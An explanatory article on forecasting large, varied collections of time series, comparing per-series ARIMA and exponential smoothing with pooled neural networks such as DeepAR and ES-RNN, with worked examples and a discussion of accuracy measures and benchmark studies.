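# Neural networks and ARIMA-type models on large, varied collections of time series: where the networks' advantage comes from and where it fails

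## Forecasting many series: the models and how they are scored

Time series forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values from past values recorded at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or a hospital's daily admissions. Many organisations need such forecasts for thousands of series at once. For decades, forecasters mostly fitted a separate small statistical model to each series, and the best known of these models is ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average). In the past decade, many have instead trained one neural network on all the series together, and these networks now often forecast more accurately. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that a network can represent nonlinear patterns, which ARIMA cannot. Another is that a single model is trained on data from every series, which could also benefit a linear model. Some researchers also doubt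 how far the networks' advantage extends, since small models have proved hard to beat on many kinds of data.

Suppose a forecaster has 10,000 monthly series from shops, hospitals and a national statistics office. Each has five years of history, or 60 values, and the forecaster must predict the next 12. This set of series, or collection, is heterogeneous, meaning that its series differ in subject, scale and pattern. Other collections also mix yearly, monthly and hourly data. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) compared 61 methods on a heterogeneous collection of 100,000 series in *The M4 Competition*. The boundary between heterogeneous and homogeneous collections is not sharp, since even a single kind of data, such as daily cash demand at English cash machines, can contain many different patterns. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021) sorted many public datasets into the two groups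 in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, but called their sorting loose and subjective.

Some series are harder to forecast because they are short, intermittent or non-stationary. A series is short when it has few values relative to the number of coefficients a model needs. A monthly series of 20 values includes each calendar month at most twice, too seldom to tell a seasonal peak from chance variation. An intermittent series is mostly zeros, as spare-part sales often are. A non-stationary series changes in level, spread or pattern over time. *Stationarity and differencing*, a page of Duke University course notes, defines a stationary series as one whose mean, variance and autocorrelation (the correlation between values a fixed time apart) stay constant.

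### ARIMA

An ARIMA model combines three operations. The first is autoregression: the forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of the last few values.

Differencing replaces the series with its month-to-month changes. A series that drifts upward has no constant mean, but its monthly changes may have one, and the autoregression then applies to the changes. "Integrated" in the name refers to this step. *Notes on nonseasonal ARIMA models* explains that statisticians call a series integrated if it needs differencing to become stationary.

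The moving-average part adds a weighted share of the model's own recent forecast errors to the next forecast, and has little to do with the everyday moving average. If last month's value was 5 above the forecast, a weight of −0.4 lowers the next forecast by 2, which makes sense if part of the surprise was temporary.

The notation ARIMA(p, d, q) gives the number of past values, the number of times the forecaster differences the series, and the number of past errors. With one of each, the model is

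wₜ = c + φwₜ₋₁ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁,  where wₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁.

Here yₜ is the value in month t, wₜ is the change from the month before, and εₜ is the part of that change that the model did not predict. In this example, c = 1, φ = 0.5 and θ = −0.4. Sales were 112 two months ago and 120 last month, so the latest change is 8. The model had forecast 115 for last month, so the latest error is 5. The next error is unknown, so the forecast uses its expected value, zero. The forecast change is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 8 − 0.4 × 5 = 3, and the forecast for next month is 120 + 3 = 123.

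For the month after that, the forecast change replaces the observed one and there is no longer a known error to include, so the new change is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 and the forecast is 125.5. Repeating the step gives 127.75 for the third month. The monthly changes approach 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so a year ahead the forecast is close to a straight line.

Monthly data usually need seasonal terms as well. Seasonal differencing subtracts from each value the value 12 months earlier, and seasonal autoregressive and moving-average terms use values and errors from 12 or 24 months back. The forecaster must choose all these orders for every series. In their section on ARIMA in the survey *Forecasting* (2020), Franses and Meeran point out that the usual tests for differencing have limited power. With 10,000 series the choice has to be automatic, and software such as R's auto.arima function compares candidate models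 under a penalty for extra coefficients.

ARIMA is linear because its forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of past observations. The error terms do not alter this, because each error is an observation minus an earlier forecast, which was also a weighted sum. If last month's sales in the example had been 130 instead of 120, the forecast would have been 134 instead of 123, and a further 10 would add a further 11. The effect is the same whether sales are high or low, rising or falling, whereas a nonlinear model can treat those cases differently.

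An ARIMA forecast is a linear function of past values only once the weights are fixed. Each model's weights are estimated from its own series, so 10,000 ARIMA models amount to 10,000 different linear functions.

A forecast can also be linear in a model's parameters, in outside variables such as price, or in time, as Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) note in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*. They warn against treating "linear" as a synonym for "statistical". Exponential smoothing with a multiplicative trend is a classical statistical method but is nonlinear, and linear support vector regression comes from machine learning.

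### Exponential smoothing, Theta and seasonal naive

Exponential smoothing, which dates from the 1940s, keeps a running estimate of the level of a series and corrects it after each new observation. In its simplest form the next forecast is

fₜ₊₁ = αyₜ + (1 − α)fₜ,

with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.3, the last forecast was 100 and the outcome was 110, the next forecast is 103. Written out in full, the forecast is an average of all past values with weights 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and so on into the past. Holt's method adds a trend that the forecaster updates in the same way, and the Holt–Winters method adds a seasonal pattern. The automatic version, AutoETS, chooses among the members of this family for each series.

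Exponential smoothing and ARIMA overlap. In the formula above, each forecast equals the previous one plus α times the latest error. Since every observation is a forecast plus an error, the change in the series from one month to the next equals the new error minus (1 − α) times the old one. That is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ = α − 1. Comparing the two methods therefore partly means comparing special cases of the same model.

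The Theta method became well known through the M3 competition, published in 2000, where it beat all other entries on about 3,000 series. *The Optimised Theta Method* (Fioruci, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2015) describes its steps. The forecaster first tests for seasonality and divides out any that is present. The forecaster then fits a straight trend line to the adjusted data by least squares and calculates a second line, equal to twice the adjusted data minus the trend line, which doubles every departure from the trend. Finally, the forecaster extends the trend line into the future, forecasts the second line by simple exponential smoothing, averages the two forecasts and restores the seasonality.

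Equal weights are natural because the average of the two lines is exactly the original series. Simple exponential smoothing gives a flat forecast, so averaging it with the trend line continues the past trend at half its slope. Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, proved that the forecasts are equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with a drift, a constant amount added each month.

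The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season of the last cycle, so the forecast for next January is last January's value. It has no coefficients to estimate. According to the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, it is the best possible forecast when each value equals the value one cycle earlier plus random noise. It serves mainly as a baseline, since a method that cannot beat it on seasonal data is not worth the effort.

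### A small neural network

The simplest neural forecaster is a feed-forward network that maps the last M values of a series to the next one. M is the model's memory. Between input and output stands a layer of hidden units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the M inputs, adds a constant, and replaces the result by zero if it is negative. The forecast is a weighted sum of the units' outputs:

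hⱼ = max(0, bⱼ + wⱼ₁yₜ + wⱼ₂yₜ₋₁ + …)

fₜ₊₁ = a + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …

The operation max(0, ·) is the only nonlinear step. For example, a network with a memory of two might have two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, yₜ) and h₂ = max(0, yₜ − yₜ₋₁), and forecast h₁ + 0.5h₂. If sales rise from 100 to 110, the forecast is 110 + 5 = 115. If they fall from 110 to 100, the second unit outputs zero and the forecast is 100. The network predicts a further rise half as large after a rise but no change after a fall, which no single linear autoregression can do.

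Without max(0, ·), the same network computes yₜ + 0.5(yₜ − yₜ₋₁), which equals 1.5yₜ − 0.5yₜ₋₁. This is an autoregression on two past values, and after a fall from 110 to 100 it gives 95. With any number of hidden units, the network is still an autoregression, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is a weighted sum. The coefficient of the i-th most recent value is v₁w₁ᵢ + v₂w₂ᵢ + …. The textbook chapter *Neural network models* notes that a network on p past values with no hidden units is an ARIMA(p,0,0) model, except that its coefficients aren't restricted to values that keep the series stationary. The network has no moving-average term, but using many past values can largely make up for that, because past errors are themselves combinations of past values.

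Training turns the history into a table. With a memory of 12, a series of 60 months yields 48 rows, each with 12 consecutive values as inputs and the following value as the target. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average error over the rows. Montero-Manso and Hyndman used a plain network of this kind, with five layers of 32 units, and used the error on a withheld 15% of the rows to decide when to stop training. Such a network has several thousand weights, while an ARIMA model has only a few coefficients. To forecast 12 months ahead, they fed each forecast back in as an input for the next, as in the ARIMA example. A network can also have 12 outputs and forecast the whole year at once.

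### Linear or nonlinear, per-series or pooled

Forty-eight rows are far too few to determine several thousand weights. The forecaster can get 480,000 rows by rescaling each series, so that large hospitals do not dominate small shops, and then stacking the tables of all 10,000 series. A per-series model has parameters estimated from one series alone, while a pooled model is a single function with parameters estimated from all the series together. Researchers call these local and global models.

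Pooling affects only how a model's parameters are estimated. To forecast one shop's sales, a pooled model of this kind takes that shop's last M values as input, and no values from other series. Januschowski and colleagues stress this because pooled models are easy to confuse with multivariate models, which explicitly describe how several series move together. They also mention hybrids, in which some parameters are shared across the whole collection and others are specific to single series.

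Whether a model is linear and whether it is pooled are separate questions, and all four combinations exist.

| | Linear in past values | Nonlinear in past values |
|---|---|---|
| **Per-series** | An ARIMA model for each series | A small network for each series |
| **Pooled** | One autoregression, fitted by least squares to the stacked rows of all series | One network, trained on the stacked rows of all series |

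Networks for single series are older than pooled ones. In the 1990s, Faraway and Chatfield's *Time series forecasting with neural networks* compared several networks with ARIMA and Holt–Winters on a well-known series of airline data. They found that a network that fitted the past data well could still forecast badly. Standard software still includes networks for single series. The R function documented in *nnetar {forecast}* trains a number of small networks on one series from random starting weights and averages their forecasts. The documentation describes the result as similar to an autoregression "but with nonlinear functions".

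The pooled autoregression is less familiar but more useful for the argument, because it has the same linear form as the autoregressive part of ARIMA. If it forecasts better than ARIMA, the reason cannot be nonlinearity. It also has far fewer coefficients. With a memory of 12, it has 13 for the whole collection of 10,000 series, while ARIMA models with three coefficients each would need 30,000.

Most published contests compare a separate ARIMA model for each series with one network for all of them, so the models differ in both nonlinearity and pooling. If the network wins, the result can't show how much each contributed. Comparing a pooled network with a pooled autoregression isolates nonlinearity, and comparing a pooled autoregression with per-series ARIMA comes close to isolating pooling, although the memory, the rescaling of the data and the error minimised in fitting often differ too.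 The common labels "statistical" and "machine learning" obscure these differences, and Januschowski and colleagues call the distinction "probably of a tribal nature".

### Measures of accuracy

To test a method, the forecaster withholds the last 12 months of each series, fits the method to the rest and compares its forecasts with the withheld values. If every series is cut off at the same date, the result can depend on what happened around that date. Fioruci and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test from several dates when there is enough history. Using a large collection only partly solves the problem, because a recession can affect thousands of series in the same month.

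The errors then need a common scale. An error of 50 is small for a hospital with 2,000 monthly visits and large for a shop that sells 60 items. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, divides each error by the average size of forecast and outcome:

sMAPE = mean of 200 × |yₜ − fₜ| / (|yₜ| + |fₜ|), in per cent.

This breaks down near zero. If the outcome is zero, every positive forecast scores 200%, whether it is 0.1 or 40, and if the forecast is zero as well the score is undefined. Such failures led Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, to propose the mean absolute scaled error, MASE. It divides the mean absolute forecast error by the mean absolute error that a naive forecast makes within the history:

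MASE = (mean of |yₜ − fₜ| over the forecast months) / (mean of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the history).

For a series without seasonality m is 1, so that the naive forecast is the previous value. For seasonal monthly data m is 12 and the naive forecast is the seasonal one. Here is a series of six values, with four months of history and two months to forecast:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
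| Value | 10 | 12 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 16 |
| Absolute change within the history | | 2 | 1 | 3 | | |
| Forecast | | | | | 15 | 17 |
| Absolute error | | | | | 2 | 1 |

The average change within the history is (2 + 1 + 3)/3 = 2 and the average forecast error is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, so MASE is 0.75. Lower is better, but a method that is as accurate as the naive forecast does not necessarily score exactly 1. Repeating the last known value, 14, for both months gives errors of 3 and 2 and a MASE of 1.25. The denominator measures errors one month ahead, and errors two or more months ahead are usually larger.

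The score also depends on how much the series changed from one period to the next in the past. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) points out that two series with identical forecasts and outcomes can have different scores. If the history had been 13, 14, 13, 14, the average change would have been 1 and the same two forecasts would have scored 1.5. A series that barely changed in the past can therefore add a very large value to the average over the collection, and if it never changed, its score is infinite or undefined. MASE also uses absolute errors, which favour forecasting the median over the mean. This matters most in series with many zeros.

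The M4 competition ranked its entries by the overall weighted average (OWA), according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. The organisers averaged sMAPE and MASE over all the series, divided each average by a benchmark's average, and took the mean of the two ratios. The benchmark removes any seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back. For the six-month series, which has no seasonal pattern, sMAPE is 9.3% for the forecast and 16.3% for the benchmark, a ratio of 0.57. The ratio for MASE is 0.75/1.25 = 0.60, so OWA is 0.58. A method with an OWA below 1 beats the benchmark on average but can still do worse than it on most of the individual series.

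All these measures score a single predicted value for each month. Newer benchmarks also score the whole predicted distribution, usually with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the distribution with the value that occurred. MASE remains in use alongside it. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores on the GIFT-Eval benchmark for two pretrained forecasters, which are large networks trained in advance on other series. It still uses seasonal naive as the baseline for the continuous ranked probability score.

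## The case for a small statistical model for each series

The argument for fitting a small model to each series starts from how little information one series contains. Suppose a hospital's monthly admissions follow an autoregression with a true coefficient of 0.5, so on average half of any departure from the mean persists into the next month. With 60 months of data, the standard error of the estimated coefficient is about √((1 − 0.5²)/60) = 0.11. An estimate between 0.28 and 0.72 would be unsurprising, and with only 24 months that range widens to 0.15–0.85.

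In a linear model, the error in estimating each coefficient adds roughly σ²/n to the expected squared error of the next forecast, where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of observations. With 60 observations, three coefficients add about 5% of σ², and 13 add about 22%. An extra coefficient improves the forecast only if the pattern it captures reduces the expected squared error by more than σ²/n.

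A simple model can forecast better than a general one that contains it as a special case. The general model always fits the past at least as well, but it has to estimate quantities that the simple model fixes in advance. If the fixed values are nearly right, fixing them is better than estimating them. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos recall in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (2018) that theoretical statisticians once refused to believe exponential smoothing could forecast better than ARIMA. Hyndman and Khandakar report in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* that exponential smoothing beat ARIMA on the seasonal series of the M3 competition, although ARIMA did better on the annual ones. Hyndman tentatively suggested that choosing from the larger ARIMA family adds uncertainty, while the smaller exponential smoothing family already covers almost all real business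 and economic series.

Building trend and seasonality into a model also reduces the amount of data it needs. For monthly data, Holt–Winters smoothing assumes that the seasonal pattern repeats every 12 months, so only its shape has to be estimated. A plain network has to learn the repetition from the data as well, and five years of data contain only five examples of each calendar month.

### How AutoARIMA chooses a model

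AutoARIMA applies this caution automatically. Hyndman and Khandakar published the procedure in 2008, and R's auto.arima function uses a variation of it.

The procedure first determines how many times to difference the series. A series needs differencing if it has a unit root, meaning that the effect of a shock never fades. The KPSS test starts by assuming no unit root and computes a running total of the series' deviations from its mean. In a stationary series, positive and negative deviations soon cancel, but a wandering series stays on one side of its mean for long stretches, so the total becomes large. If the totals are too large for a stationary series, the procedure differences the series and tests again, taking at most two differences. For seasonal data, it determines before these tests whether to take a seasonal difference.

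Most other unit-root tests assume that a series has a unit root unless the data contradict it. Hyndman and Khandakar rejected these tests because they lead to too many differences, which harms forecasts. A penalised measure of fit such as AICc, described below, cannot be used to choose the number of differences, because differencing changes the data and so the fits are not comparable.

Once the differencing is fixed, the procedure searches for the numbers of autoregressive and moving-average terms. R Documentation's *Fit best ARIMA model to univariate time series* gives default limits of five for p and q and two for their seasonal counterparts, which allows 6 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations. Fitting all of them to each of 10,000 series would take a long time, so the search is stepwise. For non-seasonal data it starts with ARIMA(0,d,0), ARIMA(1,d,0), ARIMA(0,d,1) and ARIMA(2,d,2) and keeps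 the best. It then tries that model's neighbours, changing p, q or both by one and adding or removing the constant. It moves to a neighbour that is better and repeats this until none is. For seasonal data it also varies the seasonal orders.

In a series differenced once, the constant produces a straight-line trend. After two differences it would produce a quadratic trend, which the textbook section *ARIMA modelling in R* calls "particularly dangerous when forecasting", so the procedure always omits the constant then.

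"Better" in this search means a lower AICc, the corrected version of Akaike's information criterion:

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted model, and k is the number of estimated parameters. *Estimation and order selection*, another textbook section, counts the noise variance as one of these parameters. An ARIMA(2,1,1) model with a constant therefore has k = 5: two autoregressive coefficients, one moving-average coefficient, the constant and the variance.

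For a model with five parameters (k = 5), the small-sample term in AICc is 60/18 = 3.33 with 24 observations and 60/194 = 0.31 with 200. A sixth parameter would raise it to 4.94 and 0.44. Including the ordinary penalty of 2 per parameter, the sixth parameter raises the total penalty by 3.6 points in the short series and 2.1 in the long one. If the errors are normally distributed, it lowers AICc only if it reduces their variance by at least 14% in the short series and about 1% in the long one.

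The search can miss the model with the lowest AICc. In *ARIMA modelling in R*, the default settings select ARIMA(3,1,0) for euro-area electrical equipment orders, but switching off the approximations that speed up the search leads to ARIMA(3,1,1). Published results for "AutoARIMA" therefore depend somewhat on the software and its settings.

### Averaging several models

Several models often have almost the same AICc, so the data give little reason to prefer one of them. Forecasters can average the models' forecasts instead of choosing. Suppose three models forecast 94, 103 and 108 and the outcome is 100. Their absolute errors are 6, 3 and 8, which average 5.7. The average forecast is 101.7, and its error is 1.7 because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If all three forecasts had been too high, the error of the average forecast would have equalled the average error. The absolute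 error of the average forecast is therefore never larger than the average absolute error of the individual forecasts, though the best individual forecast may still be more accurate.

The gain from averaging depends on how similar the members' errors are. For three unbiased forecasts with equal error variances and a correlation of ρ between each pair of errors, the error variance of the average is (1 + 2ρ)/3 times that of a single forecast. This ratio is 67% when ρ = 0.5 and 93% when ρ = 0.9. Methods that smooth the same series in slightly different ways make similar errors, so averaging their forecasts helps only modestly.

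Makridakis and colleagues averaged the forecasts of simple exponential smoothing, Holt's method and damped-trend smoothing, a version of Holt's method in which the trend gradually flattens. On monthly M3 series, the combination had an average sMAPE of 10.97%, compared with 11.26%, 11.51% and 11.02% for the three methods alone, so it barely beat the best of them. On another subset of M3, which Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos used for a competition whose results appeared in 2011, the combination did slightly worse than damped-trend smoothing, with 15.93% against 15.90%. The main benefit of combining is that the forecaster does not need to know in advance which method will do best.

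Averaging forecasts does not protect against a fault that all the averaged models share. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, simulated series from nine known processes and tested several methods, including an average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA. In at least one scenario, each classical method, including the average, had an error at least 2.2 times that of the best method. The largest failures occurred when a series covered only two seasonal cycles and the automatic procedures chose models without seasonality.

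### The 2018 study of M3 series

Makridakis and colleagues began their 2018 study after failing to replicate a paper that reported remarkably accurate stock-market forecasts. Their requests for details went unanswered. Makridakis and colleagues complained that papers on new machine learning methods often used very few series and left out simple benchmarks. Networks had not come out ahead in larger comparisons. In M3, an automated network had an average sMAPE of 14.1%, against 14.0% for ARIMA and 13.0% for Theta. None of the 22 networks and related methods in the 2011 competition beat Theta.

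For their own comparison, they took 1,045 monthly M3 series of 81 to 126 months and withheld the last 18 months of each. They fitted eight statistical and ten machine learning methods separately to each series. One of the machine learning methods was the multilayer perceptron, a feed-forward network that here had one hidden layer and between one and five past values as inputs. With five inputs, it had 11 hidden units and 78 weights to learn from between 58 and 103 rows of training data. The Bayesian neural network had the same structure but estimated its weights under a prior distribution, which discourages large weights.

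These two networks had the lowest sMAPE of the ten machine learning methods on forecasts one month ahead, so the researchers tested only these two over the full 18 months. Each network used its earlier forecasts as inputs for later ones. The table gives averages over all 18 months, with computing time as a multiple of the time for a naive forecast.

| Method | sMAPE (%) | MASE | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
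| Theta | 10.89 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| Combination of three smoothing methods | 10.97 | 0.91 | 2.7 |
| Damped-trend smoothing | 11.02 | 0.92 | 2.1 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 11.26 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| AutoETS | 11.26 | 0.92 | 57 |
| ARIMA | 11.28 | 0.89 | 74 |
| Holt's method | 11.51 | 0.94 | 1.8 |
| Bayesian neural network | 12.09 | 0.93 | 142 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 12.29 | 0.96 | 246 |
| Seasonally adjusted naive forecast | 12.77 | 1.05 | 1.5 |

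On sMAPE, every statistical method except the naive benchmark beat both networks. The Bayesian network trailed Theta by 0.4 percentage points over the first six months and by 1.6 points over the last six. The results were closer on MASE, where the Bayesian network beat both simple exponential smoothing and Holt's method. ARIMA and Theta beat the networks on both measures, but the researchers' summary that statistical methods dominated on both is too strong.

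The one-month forecasts point to over-fitting as a likely reason. An over-fitted model has adapted to chance variation in the history that does not recur. The perceptron fitted the history more closely than ARIMA, with a mean squared error of 2.11% of the squared mean of the series against 2.59%, but it forecast less accurately, with an sMAPE of 8.39% against 7.19%. A radial basis function network had the closest fit of all, at 1.66%, and an sMAPE of 9.57%. Makridakis and colleagues attributed ARIMA's advantage to its penalty for extra parameters. The perceptron's training stopped only at a fixed maximum of 500 iterations, with no check for over-fitting along the way.

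However, a close fit did not always lead to poor forecasts. AutoETS fitted almost as closely as the perceptron, at 2.30, but had the best sMAPE, 7.12%. The model's structure and number of free parameters seem to matter more than closeness of fit.

Preprocessing also made a large difference. On the original data, the perceptron's one-month sMAPE was 9.15%, worse than the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Removing the seasonal pattern first lowered it to 8.16%. The researchers chose the final preprocessing by the perceptron's MASE on the withheld months, which gave the perceptron a slight advantage. A different choice would have lowered its sMAPE to 7.96%, still well above ARIMA's.

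More elaborate training did not help. Fitting 18 separate perceptrons to a series, one for each month ahead, gave an sMAPE of 12.77%, no better than the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. It also took about 4,000 times as long as the naive forecast.

### What the networks lacked

Each of these networks learned from a single series of at most 108 observations. Januschowski and colleagues argue that only models with few free parameters can learn reliably from so little data. Networks with millions of parameters work well when they train on enough related series, and had by then improved on the mixed results of networks trained on single series. The 2018 results support a small model over a large one when both must learn from a single short series, but they do not test networks trained on many series.

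Makridakis and two colleagues acknowledged that longer series or nonlinear patterns might favour machine learning, and suggested grouping similar series and developing a method for each group. They later reported better results for networks that learn across series, in the M4 competition and, with other researchers, in a 2023 study.

The networks also used very few past values, at most five for the perceptron and three for the two recurrent networks, while a seasonal ARIMA model can use values from 12 or 24 months back. Seasonal adjustment partly compensated for this, but it removes only a fixed seasonal pattern.

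Pooling also changes how much computing time a network needs. Januschowski and colleagues report that on a large set of weekly retail series, AutoETS needed about 30 milliseconds per series, while a pooled recurrent network needed about an hour of training and then 100 milliseconds per series. At those speeds, forecasting 10,000 series takes five minutes with AutoETS and 77 minutes with the network, or 17 minutes if the network is already trained. The network is still slower, but its training time no longer grows with each added series.

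Januschowski and colleagues object to the study's conclusion as well as its design. They cite its statement that machine learning models are less accurate than statistical ones as an example of the sweeping claims these labels lead to. In practice, they write, "statistical" in such comparisons means variants of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, and "machine learning" means either everything else or just networks and random forests. They prefer to classify models by whether they are per-series or pooled, and by how much of their structure comes from assumptions rather than data. In those terms, the study compared per-series models that make strong assumptions with per-series models that make weak ones. Models with strong assumptions need less data when those assumptions are roughly right, and trend and seasonality are common in business series, so the statistical models' greater accuracy is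 unsurprising.

### The complaint about weak baselines

Januschowski and colleagues do agree with Makridakis and colleagues that machine learning researchers should compare their methods with the best standard ones, such as those in R's forecast package. Critics now make the same complaint about evaluations of pretrained forecasters. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, lists "reporting of suboptimal statistical models" among the faults of current benchmarks, along with very small test sets and possible overlap between training and test data. Ebrahim and colleagues also criticize evaluations for using poorly tuned classical models instead of the combinations that win forecasting competitions. Beating AutoARIMA alone therefore doesn't show that a network beats the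 best forecasts small models can produce.

A company may also already have a simple rule that works. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) compares 24 methods on data from an online marketplace, including six pretrained forecasters and the marketplace's own rule, which takes last year's value for the same month and adjusts it for recent momentum. Hyndman argues in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* that a small lead in MASE may not justify a model that takes ten times as long to run or does poorly on new data.

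The complaint about weak baselines can apply to networks as well as statistical models, because both can be tested without suitable preprocessing. Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, tested 11 models on about 29,000 M4 series with 16 combinations of differencing, seasonal differencing, scaling and a variance-stabilising transformation. Without added preprocessing, the models that have such steps built in, including ARIMA, AutoETS, Theta and some recent networks, all had a lower MASE than the models that don't. Choosing the best combination for each series improved accuracy by 27% to 87%, depending on the model, and made simple models competitive with complex ones. Part of ARIMA's lead over a plain network may therefore come from differencing, which a network can also use, rather than from its small number of coefficients.

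The same experiment also gives some support to treating each series separately. When Galindo Padilha and colleagues applied both kinds of differencing and the variance transformation to every series, the errors of several models increased enormously, partly because many of the series were not seasonal. AutoARIMA's tests are meant to prevent this mistake. In practice, the gain from treating each series separately depends on how well a forecaster can choose the right treatment before the outcomes are known.

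ARIMA itself may have room for improvement. *MetaARIMA* (2026) replaces AutoARIMA's search with metalearning, which uses other series to predict a suitable form of the model for a new one. The pretrained forecaster Chronos-2 had the best average MASE on all three monthly collections, but MetaARIMA tied with it or came second on two of them, ahead of the pretrained forecasters Moirai 2 and TimesFM. However, MetaARIMA is not a purely per-series method, because it estimates the coefficients from one series but chooses the form of the model using what it has learned from others.

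## The case for neural networks that learn shared nonlinear patterns

Advocates of neural networks accept that one can learn little from a single short series. But they expect many series to share patterns that a linear model cannot represent and that appear too rarely in any one series for a network to learn them from that series alone. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, argue that data from related series let a forecaster fit more complex, and so potentially more accurate, models without over-fitting. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, calls learning from many series both the strength of machine learning and a requirement for using it successfully.

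Saturation is one such pattern. Suppose monthly sales of a new product cannot exceed 1,000 units. Each month, sales grow by half their current level times the unused share of that limit. At 100 units they grow by 0.5 × 100 × 0.9 = 45, at 500 by 125, and at 900 by 45 again. A linear function of current sales that is right at 100 and 900 predicts growth of 45 at 500 too. The product's first few months also show no sign of the later slowdown. Older products have already gone through it, so a network trained on their histories could learn that growth tends to level off.

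Trend and season can also interact. If December sales are always 30% above trend, they exceed it by 30 units when the trend is at 100 and by 300 when it is at 1,000. Small models can handle this case, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition and Holt–Winters smoothing has a multiplicative version. The argument for networks is stronger for patterns that a forecaster would not think to build in, such as a holiday peak that is larger for new products than for old ones. In *M4 Forecasting Competition*, Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018) similarly see "no particular reason" to assume that a trend is linear, except that a linear trend is easy to fit.

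### DeepAR

Salinas and two colleagues at Amazon designed DeepAR to forecast demand for retail products. Some products sell thousands of times as much as others, but a network's nonlinear units work well only over a limited range of inputs. DeepAR therefore divides each series by its own scale factor ν, which is one plus the series' average over the past values the network uses. A product that averages nine sales a week has ν = 10, so if it sold 20 last week, the network receives 2.

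The network is recurrent, meaning that it reads the series one value at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next:

hₜ = h(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁/ν, xₜ)

Here hₜ is the state in week t, zₜ₋₁ is the previous week's sales, and xₜ contains facts known in advance, such as the week of the year and the product's age and category. The function h is the same for every product. It consists of LSTM (long short-term memory) cells, which learn how much of the old state to keep at each step, so a value from months ago can still influence the forecast.

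DeepAR uses the state to calculate a probability distribution for the week's sales. For counts it uses the negative binomial distribution, with mean μ and variance μ + αμ². If the network's scaled mean is 1.3, multiplying by ν gives μ = 13. With α = 0.2, the variance is 46.8 and the standard deviation is 6.8, almost twice what it would be if α were zero. The network calculates α as well as μ, so it can predict a wider range for products with erratic sales.

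Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability the network assigns to the sales that occurred. Products with very high sales are rare, so training selects each example with a probability proportional to ν. To forecast several weeks, DeepAR draws a random value from the first week's distribution, feeds it back into the network as if it were real, and draws a value for the next week. Repeating this 200 times gives 200 possible futures, from which a retailer can estimate median sales or the risk of running out of stock.

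Salinas and colleagues tested DeepAR on car-parts data and Amazon sales data. The table gives errors in predicting the 50th and 90th percentiles, averaged over several forecast periods and divided by the error of the strongest earlier method.

| Method | Car parts (1,046 monthly series) | Amazon sample (39,700 weekly series) | Amazon (534,884 weekly series) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
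| Similar network without scaling or weighted sampling | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| AutoETS | 1.23 | 1.07 | 1.11 |

On the Amazon sample, the network without scaling did worse than AutoETS, even though, like DeepAR, it was nonlinear and learned from all the series. DeepAR also had calendar and product information that AutoETS lacked. The comparisons on these sales data did not include ARIMA. The series in each collection came from a single company, so they were less varied than those of M4.

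The Amazon forecasts show a shared holiday pattern. DeepAR's uncertainty grew with the forecast horizon, as expected, but it also rose in the last quarter of the year and fell soon after. The strongest earlier method assumes that uncertainty grows linearly. A product with two years of history has had only two holiday seasons, too few to estimate how much less predictable they are.

### ES-RNN

Smyl, then a data scientist at Uber, developed ES-RNN (exponential smoothing–recurrent neural network) for the M4 competition. The competition's series came without dates, so a network could not tell which values were from December. Seasonal patterns also differed from one series to the next. Smyl and colleagues also report that networks trained on many series "average their responses too much" and produce forecasts that are not specific enough to each series.

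ES-RNN therefore gives each series its own smoothing equations. For monthly data they are

lₜ = αyₜ/sₜ + (1 − α)lₜ₋₁

sₜ₊₁₂ = βyₜ/lₜ + (1 − β)sₜ

The level lₜ is a smoothed version of the series without its seasonal pattern, and sₜ is the seasonal factor for month t. Each series has its own α, β and 12 starting seasonal factors, 14 numbers in all.

Suppose the level in November was 100, the December factor is 1.3, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. If December sales are 143, the seasonally adjusted value is 143/1.3 = 110, and the level rises to 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 100 = 102. The factor for next December becomes 0.1 × 143/102 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.31.

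The shared network receives a window of recent values, each divided by the latest level and by its own seasonal factor. Typical inputs are therefore close to one, whatever the size of the series. ES-RNN takes their logarithms, which reduces the influence of outliers, and adds a code for the subject of the series, such as finance or industry. The forecast for h months ahead reverses these steps:

fₜ₊ₕ = exp(NNₕ) × lₜ × sₜ₊ₕ

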